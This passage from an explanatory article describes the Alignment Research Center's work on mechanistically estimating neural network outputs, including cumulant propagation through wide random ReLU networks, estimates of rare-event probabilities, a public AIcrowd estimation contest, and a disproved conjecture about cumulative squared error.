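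ARC challenged others to find a method that matches sampling on this network. A single estimate could be close by luck, so the method has to do well on average over versions of the network with random noise added to the weights. Readers have since explained more of the units, and one found a simple formula that closely fits the activations of four units. These explanations rely largely on watching the network run, and none has yet led to an estimate from the weights that competes with sampling. In June 2026, Hilton and colleagues still described the problem as challenging for trained networks, "even for tiny models".

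### Following a distribution through a network

ARC has had more success with much larger networks whose weights are random. It uses cumulant propagation, which summarises all the values a layer could produce and updates the summary from layer to layer.

We can start with a single unit. Suppose its input Z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and its output is ReLU(Z). Negative values of Z contribute nothing, so the mean output is

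∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π)

or about 0.40σ. The squared output averages σ²/2, since only half of the bell curve is positive. Subtracting the square of the mean gives a variance of about 0.34σ². If the unit computes Z from independent inputs with variance 1, then σ² is the sum of the squared weights. For a unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8, σ is 1 and the mean output is 0.40. We have found this without running a single input through the unit.

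In the next layer, the mean of a weighted sum is still the weighted sum of the means, but the sum no longer follows a bell curve exactly, because the ReLU has changed the distribution of each term. The simplest method is to use a bell curve anyway, with the right mean and variance. Suppose a second-layer unit subtracts the output of one such unit from the output of another, independent one, and applies the ReLU to the difference. The difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.83, so the estimated mean output is 0.83 × 0.40, or 0.33. The exact answer is 1/(2√π), or 0.28. The estimate is 17% too high, partly because the difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time, which never happens with a bell curve.

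The error shrinks as the number of terms grows, because a sum of many independent terms approximately follows a bell curve. If the second-layer unit adds the outputs of 50 independent units and subtracts those of 50 others, the error is about 0.1%.

A better estimate also has to describe how the distribution differs from a bell curve, which can be done with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. All higher cumulants are zero for a bell curve, so they measure the difference from it. In the example with two units, including the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate from 0.33 to 0.31.

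The version that stops at the second order works as follows.

1. Start with the distribution of the network's inputs. For independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, every covariance between different inputs is zero.

2. To pass through a table of weights W, replace the list of means μ with Wμ and the table of covariances Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.

3. To pass through the ReLU, treat each unit's input as a bell curve and calculate the new mean and variance. For two different units, multiply their covariance by the chance that the first is switched on and by the chance that the second is. If each is on half the time, a quarter of the covariance remains.

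4. Repeat the last two steps for every layer, and report the means at the end.

Researchers have used formulas of this kind since at least 1999 to follow uncertainty through a network. Wu and colleagues extended them to cumulants of any order K, which describe relationships among up to K units. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has 16.8 million entries, so they also found a way to compress the largest table.

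Wu and colleagues had to treat each unit's variance more carefully than the covariance of two different units. That covariance is typically about 1/√n in a layer of width n, so the terms that step 3 leaves out become negligible in wide networks. But a unit's variance stays near 1 at any width, so leaving out the same terms would produce an error that doesn't shrink as the network widens. When they removed this correction to the variance and a related one, the method could no longer compete with sampling.

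### What the theorems establish

The two main theorems of Wu and colleagues are about networks of width n with a fixed number of layers and independent random weights of variance 2/n. The algorithm reads the weights of one particular network, whereas most infinite-width theories describe a typical random network. The theorems describe the algorithm's squared error averaged over the random choice of network.

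Sampling reaches a mean squared error of about ε² with 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² operations, so the total time is about n²/ε². According to the first theorem, cumulant propagation can match this as long as ε shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. Under the second theorem, the time falls to about n/ε², a factor of n less than sampling, but only if ε² is at most about 1/n².

The second-order version shows where the factor comes from. Multiplying n × n tables takes about n³ operations, as many as n runs of the network. With that much computation, sampling has a squared error of about 1/n, and the second-order method has one of about 1/n². For a width of 256, the second-order method's squared error is about 0.000015, which sampling would need about 65,000 runs to match. The theorem doesn't guarantee a speed-up when only a rough answer is needed.

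The guarantee covers only the average error over random networks, so the estimate for any one network can be badly wrong. If the average squared error is ε², up to 1% of the networks could have a squared error of 100ε² or more, and the algorithm doesn't identify which ones. By contrast, when sampling is used, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error for any single network whose outputs lie in a known range.

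The theorems also leave out constant factors, so they don't determine how wide a network has to be before the method has an advantage. They assume polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues think they could extend the proof, but their evidence for ReLU networks so far is experimental.

### How well it works

Wu and colleagues compared the estimates with the average of about 17 billion runs of each network. At width 256 with four hidden layers, their best versions matched the accuracy of sampling while using 10 to 100 times less computation, and in some cases over 100 times less. With two hidden layers, they used around 1,000 times less. The fourth-order version did worse than sampling in networks with eight hidden layers. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates worse.

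The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* measures computation by counting arithmetic operations. It reports that its method is often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimised the code for real hardware.

Depth is a more basic problem, since each layer's approximation errors carry into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of the order-K method grows like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly fit this. Doubling the depth would then multiply the third-order method's squared error by 8. The error of sampling, relative to the variance of a single run, doesn't grow with depth.

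The results most relevant to safety are about rare outputs. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in their networks with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of a rare event. They gave the third-order method about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling that many runs can't usefully measure probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. The third-order method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, around 2 in a million, and it outperformed the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

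The method can do this because it estimates the shape of the whole distribution and then calculates how much of it lies beyond the threshold. But these were rare values of an ordinary sum in a random network. In a trained model, a dangerous output might depend on a specific combination of features learned in training.

### Why training makes the problem harder

Low-order cumulants describe a random network well because its weights have not been arranged to produce complicated relationships. Training can arrange them that way. Suppose 20 units independently output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a later unit outputs the product of all 20. Any 20 of these 21 units are statistically independent, so only a cumulant of order 21 reveals the connection. At width 256, a full table of that order would have more than 10^50 entries. The product is easy to describe once it is known, which is why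 ARC wants to give the algorithm an explanation of such relationships.

The Alignment Research Center compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. For the inductive step, the researchers would update the explanation after each training step so that it still identifies which higher-order relationships matter. They expect this step to be much harder. One proposal is to find a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly be a random sample, but they already doubt that it works in its present form.

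Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a procedure in which researchers would detect structure as training adds it to the model, turn it into advice for the estimator, estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce that estimate. This could work even if nobody had ever seen the model fail, whereas ordinary training can't respond to a failure that never appears in its samples.

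The only demonstration of training this way so far is small. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by lowering a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the smaller network stops being random as it learns.

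The estimator also needs a formal description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues use independent bell curves, and the inputs could also come from board games or simulated physical environments, whose rules people can write down. Nobody can write a formula for the prompts that people send to a chatbot. A researcher could collect examples, but extending the method to a distribution known only through examples is an open problem. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the distribution described, just as the 3/n rule applies only to the distribution sampled.

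Later results cover other kinds of random problem. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) estimate quantities such as the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. These problems have no trained parameters either, so the algorithms don't need to be given an explanation.

### A public contest

In June 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on ARC's algorithms. Entrants submit a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each unit in the last layer, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but Hilton, Christiano and Wu wrote in their announcement that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

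The first phase didn't support that expectation. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, it used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. Under the conjectured formula, going from 4 layers to 32 multiplies the squared error of the third-order method by 512, so cumulant methods were at a large disadvantage. Entrants also had only a few weeks, so the result doesn't rule out a better mechanistic algorithm.

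One entry shows how hard it is to classify such methods without a formal definition. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) runs every network on the same fixed set of inputs. These inputs form a 5-design, so any polynomial of degree 5 or less has the same average over them as over the whole sphere. The entry scored 4.2 times better than a random-sampling reference on the public test networks. It would count as mechanistic under a rule that included every method without random sampling. But the method still depends on the assumption that behaviour on the chosen inputs is representative, so it is not mechanistic in ARC's sense.

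For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to width 1,024 with 16 layers, which made L/n eight times smaller, to make cumulant methods more competitive. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026. If a cumulant method won this phase, that would show that such methods can be competitive at 16 layers when the network is wide enough, but not whether they are competitive in deep, narrow networks.

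### A stronger conjecture fails

ARC's researchers also looked for a precise replacement for the word "mechanistic". They considered the sum of an estimator's squared errors for budgets of 1, 2, 3 and more runs. For sampling, this sum is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Their stronger conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator can always keep the sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speed-up over sampling. If this had been true, they might have been able to find mechanistic estimators by searching for algorithms with a finite sum, a property that needs no philosophical judgement.

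Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a formal version of the conjecture, in which the algorithm can learn about a function only by querying its values. They checked the counterexample in Lean. The version for ordinary computation is therefore very likely false too, though disproving it may require an extra assumption about which problems are hard to compute. They had found estimators with a finite total for several specific problems, and those results still stand.

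The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues describe it as only slight evidence against that principle. But the principle is also harder to refute, because a counterexample would have to make every mechanistic estimator do worse than sampling, and nobody can prove that while "mechanistic" has no formal definition. A finite total would have been an imperfect substitute for that definition, since methods that use carefully spaced inputs often achieve a finite total without being mechanistic.

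The work on the stronger conjecture took about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues now think this was a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.
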